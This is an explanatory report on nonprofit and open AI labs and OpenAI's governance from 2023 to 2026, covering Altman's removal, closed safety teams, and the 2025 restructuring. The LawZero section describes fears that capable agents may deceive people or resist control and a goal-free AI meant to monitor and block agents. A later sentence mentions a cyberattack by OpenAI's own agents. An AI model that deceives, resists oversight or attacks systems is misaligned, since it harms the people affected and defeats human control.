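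### AI2's change of direction in 2026

Farhadi resigned in March 2026. AI2's chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to work at the frontier of large-scale AI and that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". The board had to ask whether trying to keep up with companies was the best use of charitable money.

The Fund for Science and Technology, AI2's main donor, was having similar doubts. People with knowledge of the situation told GeekWire that the fund was replacing its annual grant to the whole institute with grants for particular proposals. They expected it to favour practical uses of AI over building open models. A spokesperson for the fund said AI2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its strategy.

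The fund's size may explain some of its caution. US law generally requires a private foundation to pay out about 5% of its assets each year, or $155 million on the fund's $3.1 billion. AI2 alone spent nearly that much in 2024, and the fund also supports bioscience and environmental work. In September 2026 the separate Allen Institute announced a project that the fund supports, in *New AI BioDesign accelerator combines experimental biology and artificial intelligence*. Clarridge (2026) reports in *Seattle researchers want AI to design biology beyond nature* that the project will cost $95 million and could lead to cancer treatments and plastic-eating enzymes. The project fits the preference for applied work that GeekWire's sources attributed to the fund.

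Farhadi went to Microsoft, where DeepMind co-founder Suleyman now leads a team working on superintelligence. GeekWire later counted at least ten former AI2 people there, including the core of the OLMo team. AI2 called this "a small number of departures". That description is fair for an institute of about 200 people, but it understates the loss to OLMo. Lambert wrote that he had not been able to start another big project of his own after Olmo 3.

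AI2 still publishes its models in full, but its latest ones are small. On 30 November 2026 it released Olmicro, a set of five models for studying how models learn, the largest with 2.7 billion parameters. The next day, in *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, it announced a research assistant with 4 billion parameters. Many of the other 2026 headlines in AI2's *Newsletter archive* are about robots, climate and medicine. AI2 had full funding for its 2026 plans, so the fund's new rules may not have their full effect until 2027.

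Allen's founding purpose covers both climate models and OLMo, so AI2 has not abandoned it, but the institute has less freedom to choose how to pursue it. A donor who provides most of a lab's money and approves funding project by project can decide which research the lab does, even without owning shares in it.

### EleutherAI and donated computers

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on Discord, an online chat service. OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3 without releasing it, and the volunteers wanted to build an equivalent that anyone could download. Safety was one of their reasons. In a history of its first year, EleutherAI argued that companies have an incentive to play down the risks of their models and discourage outsiders from looking for flaws, so independent researchers needed models of their own. Sutskever had worried in 2016 about the opposite danger, that publishing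 everything would help an unscrupulous developer.

EleutherAI's volunteers had no budget. One of them, Connor Leahy, had free access to Google's AI chips through a research programme, and the group used these to train models with up to 6 billion parameters. In January 2021 it announced a deal with CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, which would provide enough of them to train a model on the scale of GPT-3. In return, EleutherAI would publish the model, try to make a smaller version that was cheaper to run, and thank CoreWeave "very loudly". Neither side paid the other. According to EleutherAI, CoreWeave also liked the idea of breaking Microsoft's monopoly.

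A worldwide GPU shortage delayed the volunteers' effort to build a public model the size of GPT-3. The largest model the group finished, *GPT-NeoX-20B*, has 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. When EleutherAI released it in February 2022, it was the largest language model that anyone could freely download. By the end of the year it was tied for sixth, and the largest, built by others, was as big as GPT-3.

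By then many of the volunteers had left:

| Who left | Where they went |
|---|---|
| Connor Leahy and Sid Black, two of the founders | Founded Conjecture, a company that works on AI safety |
| Louis Castricato | Founded CarperAI, a lab that trains models on human preferences |
| Tanishq Abraham | Founded MedARC, which applies AI to medicine |
| Ben Wang and Leo Gao | Joined OpenAI |
| Most of those with experience of image generation | Joined Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion |

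EleutherAI wrote in its account of its second year that it was teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for free. Leahy had also found that unpaid volunteers would not do boring jobs. He wanted to keep dangerous findings private, which was hard in a group that did its research in public.

Stella Biderman, another leading member, had offers from AI companies but wanted to continue open-source work. She drew up a plan to turn the group into a nonprofit institute, and EleutherAI announced the institute in early 2023. By then, more than twenty regular contributors were doing research full time. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* lists the funders as Stability AI, CoreWeave, Canva, the investor Nat Friedman, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and the cloud company Lambda. The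 new institute still depended on AI companies, including one that had hired away its staff. Its annual revenue is about $2.8 million, according to Holdings' *Eleutherai Institute*.

The institute stopped trying to train the largest models and concentrated on studying how models work. Its leaders said this had always been the plan, and that they had trained large models only because nobody else would let researchers examine one. They had written in mid-2021, before most of the departures, that building large models was "just an important first step" towards the research they wanted to do, which suggests that their explanation was not just an excuse for having fallen behind.

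The main product of the new approach was Pythia, a set of models with between 19 million and 13 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained them all by the same method and saved copies at many points during training, so researchers can see when a model memorises a passage or picks up a bias. In *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026), AI2 calls Pythia one of the most widely used suites of its kind. AI2 designed Olmicro to do the same job with more modern models.

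### LawZero and AI without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, launched LawZero in June 2025. He thought that AI companies were racing to build agents, which pursue goals by acting in the world, and that sufficiently capable agents might deceive people or resist human control. LawZero aims to develop an alternative he calls "Scientist AI", which would form theories to explain what it observed and estimate the probability that a statement was true, but would have no goals of its own.

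Bengio wants to use such a system to supervise agents. The Scientist AI would estimate the chance that an agent's planned action would cause harm, and block the action if that chance was too high. His idea resembles the "tool" AI that Karnofsky recommended in 2012. It also faces Yudkowsky's objection that a machine built only to answer questions may still have an incentive to influence events if it is rewarded for being right.

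Bengio had watched OpenAI begin as a charity and come to depend on investors who expected a return. LawZero says it is a nonprofit so that neither markets nor governments can push it to compromise on safety. It started with about $30 million from donors including Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn, who had led Anthropic's first investment round. Bengio expected the money to pay for about 18 months of basic research, at roughly $20 million a year.

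LawZero opened without a working system, only the theory of Scientist AI that Bengio and his colleagues had described in a paper a few months earlier. In January 2026 he told Fortune that the research since then had made him much more optimistic about a technical solution. A founder's optimism is weak evidence that his method works, and a demonstration that a Scientist AI could catch harmful actions by a leading company's agent would be far stronger.

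Such a demonstration could be expensive. Bengio told The Guardian at the launch that the supervising AI must be at least as intelligent as the agent it monitors. He planned to start with open models from other labs, show that the method worked, and then persuade companies or governments to support larger versions. If he is right about the intelligence required, LawZero will eventually need compute on the scale that led OpenAI to seek investors.

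### Budgets and narrower goals

The leading AI companies spend far more than these labs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024 and that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in total in 2025.

| Lab | Yearly budget | A leading company's spending | Largest model | What it went without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2 | $145.4 million spent in 2024 | OpenAI's compute in 2024: 48 times as much | 32 billion parameters | Models at the frontier, and staff who wanted to build them |
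| EleutherAI | $2.8 million in revenue, in 2023 or later | OpenAI's compute in 2024: 2,500 times as much | 20 billion parameters | A GPT-3 of its own and, until it became an institute, a paid staff |
| LawZero | About $20 million planned for its first year | Anthropic's total in 2025: 485 times as much | None at its launch | The compute to train a large model from the start |

EleutherAI's figure may leave out donated compute, so the table may understate its resources. The gap has widened since 2024. At its budgeted rate for 2026, OpenAI would spend $152 million on compute, the full budget of AI2's five-year project, in a little over a day.

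AI2 and EleutherAI kept their purposes by giving up the most expensive way of pursuing them, which was to build the largest models. This broke no promise, because neither had said it must reach AGI first. OpenAI's founders had less freedom to do the same, since they believed that only a lab at the frontier could influence how AGI turned out. Many individual researchers still moved to organisations with investors, because they wanted to build the largest models or earn company salaries.

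Anthropic's founders would object that labs like these cannot do the most useful safety research, because they don't have the most advanced models. Pythia is a partial counterexample, since people have learned a lot from it about how models memorise text. But researchers can't use a small model to study a dangerous behaviour that appears only in much more capable systems.

The narrower goals also depend on other organisations' willingness to publish. EleutherAI could stop training large models because others had begun to release theirs, and LawZero planned to build on open models from elsewhere. Lambert warned in June 2026 that fully open methods for the later stages of training were falling further behind, and that the gap was already about as wide as it had ever been. If companies also stop releasing their weights, nonprofit labs will have to train large models themselves or study increasingly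 outdated ones.

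## The removal of Sam Altman and the departures that followed, 2023 to 2026

On 17 November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been honest with them. It is the only time an OpenAI board has used its full power over the company. Within five days almost the whole staff had threatened to leave, Altman was back, and three of the four directors who dismissed him had lost their seats. Complaints from Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had helped persuade the board. Both left in 2024 and started their own companies. By early 2026 OpenAI had closed three teams concerned with safety or the mission.

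### The board and its powers

OpenAI had nine directors at the start of 2023. Hoffman, Zilis and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, left during the year, and nobody replaced them. Three of the remaining six, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, worked at OpenAI. The other three were D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. The outsiders could now remove Altman if one insider joined them.

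Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for at least a year. He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", according to his sworn testimony of October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*).

The bylaws let a majority of the directors remove any other director by signing a document, without a meeting or warning. The nonprofit also controlled the company, so its board could dismiss the chief executive. Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *Board Control of a Charity’s Subsidiaries*, explain that the directors owed their duties to the nonprofit in light of its charitable purposes. They did not have to protect the investors' returns. The company's operating agreement advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". The three outside directors held no shares, so they would not gain from a higher valuation.

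### From 17 to 22 November

Toner, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley signed the document dismissing Altman on Thursday 16 November. They told him in a video call around noon the next day and announced the dismissal half an hour later. They said in the announcement that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered their work (OpenAI (2023)). They made Murati interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman from the board but expected him to stay in his job. He resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed. Microsoft, which had agreed to invest another $10 billion that year, had almost no notice.

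On Saturday investors pressed for Altman's return. The Verge reported at the time that the directors had agreed in principle to resign and take him back, but they let the deadline pass. On Sunday Altman went to OpenAI's office to negotiate. Murati now wanted him back too. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, describes 78 text messages the two exchanged between that evening and Monday morning. When Altman asked whether things were going well or badly, Murati answered, "Sam this is very bad." The board had decided to replace her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch.

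By Monday Nadella had hired Altman and Brockman to run a new research group at Microsoft and offered a job to everyone at OpenAI. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed it and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday 21 November, and Altman was chief executive again by the 22nd. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman accepted an outside review of what had happened. The following week, OpenAI announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board.

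### The case against Altman

Sutskever set out his complaints in a 52-page memo to the three outside directors. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He had already discussed his complaints with the directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, had asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever also wrote a memo criticising Brockman.

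Sutskever's deposition showed how little he had checked of what he wrote. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He wrote that YC had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, but he had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and he did not ask Lightcap about it. He named several people as witnesses but did not speak to them. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He now says the experience taught him the importance of firsthand knowledge.

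Sutskever said in his deposition that he had been considering Altman's removal for a year, and that he collected the screenshots when the directors asked for them. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) instead makes the memo sound like the product of a long investigation. Sutskever also had a grievance against Altman, who had reduced his role at OpenAI in October 2023.

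In video testimony for the 2026 trial, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. She testified that he had not been telling the truth, according to Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. In 2022 she had given Altman a written list of complaints about his management. She said that "constant panic" over projects and people was causing chaos, and that she kept learning of his concerns from others.

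Toner told the court there was "no one single cause" for Altman's removal. She described a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She had given examples in a 2024 interview, including that Altman had not told the board about ChatGPT before its release. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts" they could trust what he told them, and that others at OpenAI were copying his dishonesty, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra.

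| Complaint about Altman | Who made it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| He wrongly told Murati that lawyers had cleared a model to skip a safety review | Murati, under oath | Firsthand. Sutskever did not know whether the model, apparently GPT-4 Turbo, had the review anyway |
| He did not tell the board about ChatGPT in advance, or that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund | Toner | Firsthand, since she was on the board |
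| He told Sutskever and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how OpenAI would be run | Sutskever, under oath | Firsthand, but Sutskever had a personal stake in the answer |
| YC had pushed him out for similar behaviour | Sutskever, in his memo | Third-hand and unchecked |

The directors had better evidence than the memo alone, because Toner and McCauley had dealt with Altman themselves, but they acted on accusations he had not had a chance to answer.

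### Altman's answers and the 2024 review

Altman denied being dishonest, telling the jury in May 2026, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." When Musk's lawyer pointed out that people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman replied, "I have heard people say that." Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* quotes the exchange. Altman was speaking about his character in general and didn't address what Murati said about the lawyers or what Toner said about ChatGPT in these answers.

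Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that a breakdown of trust had led to the dismissal and that the old board's announcement had accurately stated its reasons. The firm also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It concluded that they had rushed the decision without telling any important stakeholders in advance, making a full inquiry or giving Altman an opportunity to respond.

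OpenAI treated the finding as support for Altman, and he rejoined the board the same day. But the finding means only that the directors could have kept him, not that they were wrong to dismiss him. Taylor told reporters that they had acted in good faith, according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). The full findings have never been public, so outsiders can't tell what the lawyers concluded about any particular accusation. Taylor and Summers had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, which made it awkward for them to supervise the review. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence.

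### Candour, safety and commerce

WilmerHale found that the directors' decision to dismiss Altman did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. Toner also denied that the board had wanted to slow the work down. Murati, despite her story about the safety review, called her own concerns "completely management related". Many people had assumed in 2023 that the directors dismissed Altman because he was moving too fast, and news reports linked the decision to a research breakthrough called Q*, which had supposedly alarmed some of the staff.

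This makes it unlikely that the board acted to stop a dangerous model. But some of the alleged dishonesty was about safety, and a board cannot judge whether a company is being careful if its chief executive misreports which models have passed review. David Schizer, who testified for Musk as an expert on nonprofits, said a board should not tolerate such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He assumed that Musk's lawyers could prove their version of events.

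OpenAI's leaders also disagreed about commerce. Murati complained in 2022 that the company's top goal was $100 million in revenue and that Altman did not care how the company reached it. Some directors thought he was too focused on expansion, according to a New York Times report that Aprill and colleagues cite. In 2023 he was also seeking billions of dollars from Middle Eastern governments for a chip venture, which Sutskever opposed. The directors gave none of this as a reason for dismissing him, but it probably made them less willing to forgive him for keeping things from them.

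A dispute over Toner's board seat may have added to the urgency. In October 2023 she and two colleagues published a paper that praised Anthropic and suggested that the release of ChatGPT had pushed competitors to hurry their safety reviews. Sutskever thought it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish this. He discussed her removal with Altman and at one point supported it. If Altman had replaced her with an ally, the board would have been split three to three and would have lost its chance to dismiss him.

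### Why the decision failed

The directors never gave the staff an example of what Altman had done. In their announcement they mentioned only his lack of candour, and on Sunday they added that his "lack of transparency" had kept them from supervising the company. They had planned the removal in secret so that he could not block it, and so they had no executives, investors or employees ready to defend the decision. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. He had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

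Murati could have helped the board most, since she had supplied much of the evidence and was now in charge. Toner testified that Murati wouldn't tell her team how much she had influenced the directors in their conversations. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which way the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati's name came first on the staff letter, which also criticised the board for replacing her. In June 2026 she said she had acted because OpenAI would otherwise probably have fallen apart, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report on a conference in San Francisco. She could have believed both that Altman managed badly and that dismissing him in this way was worse.

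Employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares, valuing OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Aprill and colleagues observe that the letter might have meant more if its signers had not stood to profit. In 2019, OpenAI had made every employee agree that the Charter took priority over their financial stake. But they were still free to resign, and the threat of a mass resignation was enough to defeat the board.

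Not everyone who signed was loyal to Altman or worried about the money. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety, told the jury she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, according to a report of her testimony reposted by Sarkari Forms. She thought Microsoft would be even less devoted to safety.

Her fear exposed a serious weakness in the board's position. When executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with its mission, Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. This was reasonable, because OpenAI was a charity meant to make AGI benefit humanity and only needed to survive if that helped. But after Microsoft's offer, destroying OpenAI would not stop the work. Most of the same people would probably have continued it at a company with no charitable purpose, where the nonprofit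 had no influence over them. Sutskever thought Toner could be right in some extreme circumstances, but he was sure she was wrong in this case.

### The approach to Anthropic

During the weekend some of the directors also considered a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI. Sutskever's deposition is the main source for this. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach. He remembered a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were excited but raised practical obstacles. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, but recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended very quickly.

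He didn't know what the obstacles were. Microsoft may have been one, since Amodei had found a clause in its 2019 contract that let it block mergers. The staff might also have objected to being led by people who had left after bitter quarrels with Brockman and Altman.

The merger proposal had some precedent. When OpenAI announced its capped-profit company in 2019, it said it was willing to merge with a "value-aligned organization" to avoid a race, even if its investors got nothing. But it had been thinking of a rival that was close to AGI, and in 2023 the directors were mainly looking for someone to run the company.

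### Superalignment and the other closed teams

When he returned, Altman told the staff that OpenAI had not lost "a single employee". Less than a year later, Sutskever, Murati and Jan Leike had all left. Leike had led the Superalignment team with Sutskever.

OpenAI had set up the team in July 2023 and given it four years to find ways of controlling AI much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had "secured to date". That amount was fixed, so the team's share of the total shrank as OpenAI bought more. If OpenAI's total compute tripled, for example, the team's share would fall to less than 7%.

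People familiar with the team's work told Fortune in May 2024 that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for compute and that it never received even the promised share. Leike, who had just resigned, wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for compute and that OpenAI's safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI might have meant to supply most of the compute later in the four years, but it closed the team after ten months.

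| Team | What it was for | Closed | OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Finding ways to control AI more intelligent than people | May 2024 | It was integrating the work more deeply into the rest of its research |
| AGI Readiness | Studying how ready OpenAI and the world were for AGI | October 2024 | It supported the decision of the team's leader, Miles Brundage, to do policy research elsewhere, and moved his staff to other teams |
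| Mission Alignment | Explaining the mission to staff and the public, and helping OpenAI keep to it | February 2026 | This was a routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company |

OpenAI's reason for closing Superalignment could be a good one, since safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model may find problems sooner than a separate team would. But a separate team has its own leader, who can ask for compute and object in public if the company doesn't provide it. After OpenAI divided the work among other teams, outsiders found it much harder to tell how much of it continued.

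Campbell belonged to AGI Readiness, which was particularly worried about a few companies controlling most of the world's AI capability. She told the jury that about half the team left OpenAI rather than take other jobs there. She could not find another role there doing the work she wanted, which she thought the mission would be hard to achieve without. Piedmont Exedra's report of her testimony also dates the closure of Superalignment to the end of 2024, but that team had closed in May. In cross-examination, OpenAI's side reminded her that AI needs enormous amounts of compute. She answered that commercial products need it, but the mission does not necessarily.

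Altman announced the Mission Alignment team on 25 September 2024, the day Murati resigned. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, was known for speaking up. As a new employee in 2018, he had interrupted Musk's farewell talk to say that Musk's plan to pursue AGI at Tesla was reckless, and Musk called him a jackass. Amodei and another colleague then gave him a small golden statue of a donkey's rear and told him never to stop being "a jackass for safety". *那个当面把马斯克怼到破防的刺头，也离开 OpenAI 了* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, recounts the episode. When the team closed, Achiam became OpenAI's "chief futurist", and he left the company that summer.

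### The exit agreements

In May 2024, days after Sutskever and Leike resigned, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it or mention that the promise existed. If they refused, they could lose their vested equity, the part of their stake they had already earned. OpenAI could also keep former employees out of its share sales. These sales were the main way to turn a stake in the private company into cash, so the threat of exclusion alone could make someone sign.

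Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to handle AGI responsibly. He refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement, even though he believed this meant giving up most of his family's wealth.

Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He wrote that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' equity. Chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely, so this doesn't prove that he lied. But he was responsible for the terms even if he hadn't read them, and the episode revived the question of his candour two months after he had rejoined the board. OpenAI removed the provision and told most former employees that their promises no longer applied.

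The agreements also mattered to people who hadn't signed them, because former employees are among the few who can say whether OpenAI keeps its promises. The company publishes only some of its research, and few outsiders know how it tests its models or divides its compute. The former employees most worried about safety could have lost a great deal of money by speaking out.

### Safe Superintelligence

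Sutskever told opposing lawyers in 2025 that he left OpenAI because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company. In June 2024 he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross, who had led AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. They said they would build only a safe superintelligence and sell no products before it was finished. They hoped this would protect the work from "short-term commercial pressures".

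SSI depends on its investors' patience, and so far they have been very patient. It raised $1 billion within three months of its founding, and in March 2025 investors valued it at $30 billion, although it had about 20 employees and no revenue. Sutskever then turned down an offer from Meta to buy SSI. Gross left for Meta that summer, and Sutskever took over as chief executive.

SSI has become less strict about its plan to release nothing before superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever said there was value in letting people see powerful AI at work, and that SSI might release something earlier. In July 2026 the chip maker Nvidia planned to invest $5 billion and help SSI increase its compute about tenfold. SSI did not need to sell products in its first two years, but it still needs compute, the same need that led OpenAI to seek investors. It has published very little, so there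 is no good way to judge whether its approach to safety works.

Sutskever has also become less hopeful about the people who run such companies. In 2017 he refused to give Musk control because he feared an AGI dictatorship. In his deposition he said that the person who ended up in charge of AGI would most likely be very good at handling power, and that choosing that person would be like choosing between politicians.

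### Thinking Machines Lab

Murati resigned while OpenAI was planning to become a for-profit company, Fortune (2024) reported. In February 2025 she launched Thinking Machines Lab, a public benefit corporation, with about 30 researchers and engineers, many of them from OpenAI. She wanted to make AI that people could understand better and adapt to their own needs, and said the company would share much of its research. It raised about $2 billion that year at a valuation of $12 billion.

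Murati's company has done much of what it promised. Its first product, Tinker, lets customers train open models on their own data. In July 2026 it released the weights of its own model, Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-3. Inkling was then the largest and most capable open model from outside China, though the company relied partly on Chinese open models to build it. Releasing the weights gave outside researchers far more to work with than OpenAI had given them by selling access to GPT-3.

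Mira Murati has had trouble keeping her staff at Thinking Machines Lab. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder, left for Meta in 2025, and two other co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. But her directors could not remove her as OpenAI's directors removed Altman. The Information reported that she has a deciding vote on the company's board, and that the founders' shares carry 100 times as many votes as ordinary shares.

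## OpenAI's restructuring and the fight over nonprofit control, 2024 to 2026

In December 2024 OpenAI's directors proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the company. The capped-profit company would become a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, and the nonprofit would become a rich charity with a minority stake in it. Former employees, law professors and other charities objected, and OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025. The restructuring it completed on 28 October 2025 left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the company but abolished the cap on investors' profits. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed conditionally not to oppose the restructuring. Thirteen months later, California was suing both the foundation and the company over a cyberattack by OpenAI's own AI agents.

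### The plan of December 2024

On 27 December, OpenAI (2024) announced a plan for a new public benefit corporation to "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the capped-profit company for shares in it, at a value set by independent financial advisers. The nonprofit would then hire its own staff and support work in fields such as health care, education and science.

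OpenAI argued mainly that it had to restructure to raise enough capital. In 2019 it had expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI, but by 2024 large companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI. OpenAI said investors would back it on that scale only if they got conventional shares. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its lawyers told California that many potential investors had declined because of its existing structure. Those who did invest had made their funding conditional on OpenAI changing that structure soon.

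OpenAI also argued that the change would be good for the charity, because the nonprofit could do little except control the company, and shares would make it one of the best-funded charities in history. It complained that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission", although in 2019 it had presented much the same rule as a safeguard.

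Miles Brundage, who had led the AGI Readiness team until that October, saw "red flags" in the plan. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024), he worried that a well-funded nonprofit on the side would make it easier for the PBC to turn into a normal company.

### Control as the charitable asset

The open letter from Not For Private Gain to the two attorneys general in April 2025 made the fullest case against the plan. Ten former OpenAI employees signed it, as did the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, an AI researcher, and Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, both economists. They argued that OpenAI's charitable purpose was to make AGI benefit humanity, and that control of a leading AI lab was the nonprofit's most valuable means of doing so. No sale price could make up for losing that control, they said, because money could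 not buy the same influence elsewhere. They compared the plan to a charity for the safe use of nuclear technology selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

The letter also disputed OpenAI's argument about capital. It argued that raising more money than rivals would serve the mission only if humanity was better off with OpenAI building AGI first, and that the best reason to think so was that a charity controlled OpenAI. Investors had complained about the profit cap, but OpenAI had not explained why removing the cap also required removing the nonprofit's control. The letter also warned that the public would lose its only enforcers if the nonprofit lost control, because the attorneys general have no power to enforce a PBC's balancing duty.

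The nonprofit's control had already failed in practice, which weakens this case. The board had used its full power once, in November 2023, and reversed itself within five days. Someone who concluded that the power was unusable might reasonably have preferred the money. But OpenAI proposed to spend the money on health care, education and science, worthy causes that have little to do with how anyone builds AGI.

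OpenAI's lawyers wrote that its "most powerful detractors", including Musk, stood to profit if it failed. During Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI also subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised the restructuring, asking about their funding and any links to him. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode who had signed the open letter, said in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena to his home demanding his private messages about a California bill on AI safety. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had supported Musk in court and that it was fair to ask who was paying for this. Encode denied taking Musk's money. Achiam, who then led OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". Kwon's question about funding was normal in a lawsuit, but it is hard to see how messages about a state bill were relevant to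 Musk's claims.

### The reversal of May 2025

On 5 May, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, said the directors had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, later said OpenAI had changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" from her and her Californian colleague, Rob Bonta. The attorneys general probably influenced the decision more than the civic leaders did, since either of them could have gone to court.

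OpenAI may have had a second motive. The Financial Times had reported in February that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover by Musk. Such rights protect the people already in charge as well as the mission.

The investors accepted the change. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, confirmed it would still invest up to $30 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025). This supports the critics' argument that OpenAI could drop the cap and keep the nonprofit in charge. Altman told employees that OpenAI would remove the cap and that everyone would have ordinary stock. He thought OpenAI might eventually need trillions of dollars to serve everyone who wanted to use its products.

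A week later, in a second letter, Not For Private Gain (2025) warned that the nonprofit would have a weaker form of control. Since 2019 the nonprofit had managed the company directly, under an agreement that put the mission ahead of profit. A controlling shareholder can usually do little more than elect directors, perhaps remove them, and vote on major transactions. Any director the nonprofit chose would have the usual PBC duty to balance the mission against shareholders' interests. If it dismissed a director for putting profit first, the replacement would have the same duty. The letter therefore asked for a clause in the PBC's certificate of incorporation that put the mission above everything else.

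### The conditions of October 2025

Jennings had opened her review in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis to advise her. Bonta and OpenAI signed the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on 27 October 2025. Jennings announced her own conditions the next day in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The table compares the result with what came before and draws mainly on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

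| | Capped-profit company, 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit's power | Managed the company | A minority shareholder's | Appoints the company's directors and can stop a release on safety grounds |
| Mission ahead of profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| The nonprofit's money | All profits above the cap, and reportedly about 2% of the equity | Reportedly about $30 billion in shares | 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more |
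| Control of AGI once built | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not reserved | Not reserved |

The Foundation's power over OpenAI Group, the PBC, comes from a special class of stock, Class N, which is separate from its ordinary shares. This stock gives the Foundation the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them at any time. The Foundation must also approve in writing any move to change the mission, sell the company or create other shares that can vote for directors. It can lose the Class N stock only if its own board gives it up.

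According to Not For Private Gain, shareholders as well as the Foundation can remove directors. Removal by shareholders takes a two-thirds vote, and they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted its 26% of the shares against removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to vote for it, so removal is unlikely unless nearly all the other investors want it. Even then, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

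The PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding "safety and security issues." This is roughly half of what the critics had asked for in May. The rule covers everything the Safety and Security Committee decides, but the memorandum does not otherwise define "safety and security issues," so lobbying against a safety law, for example, might fall outside the rule.

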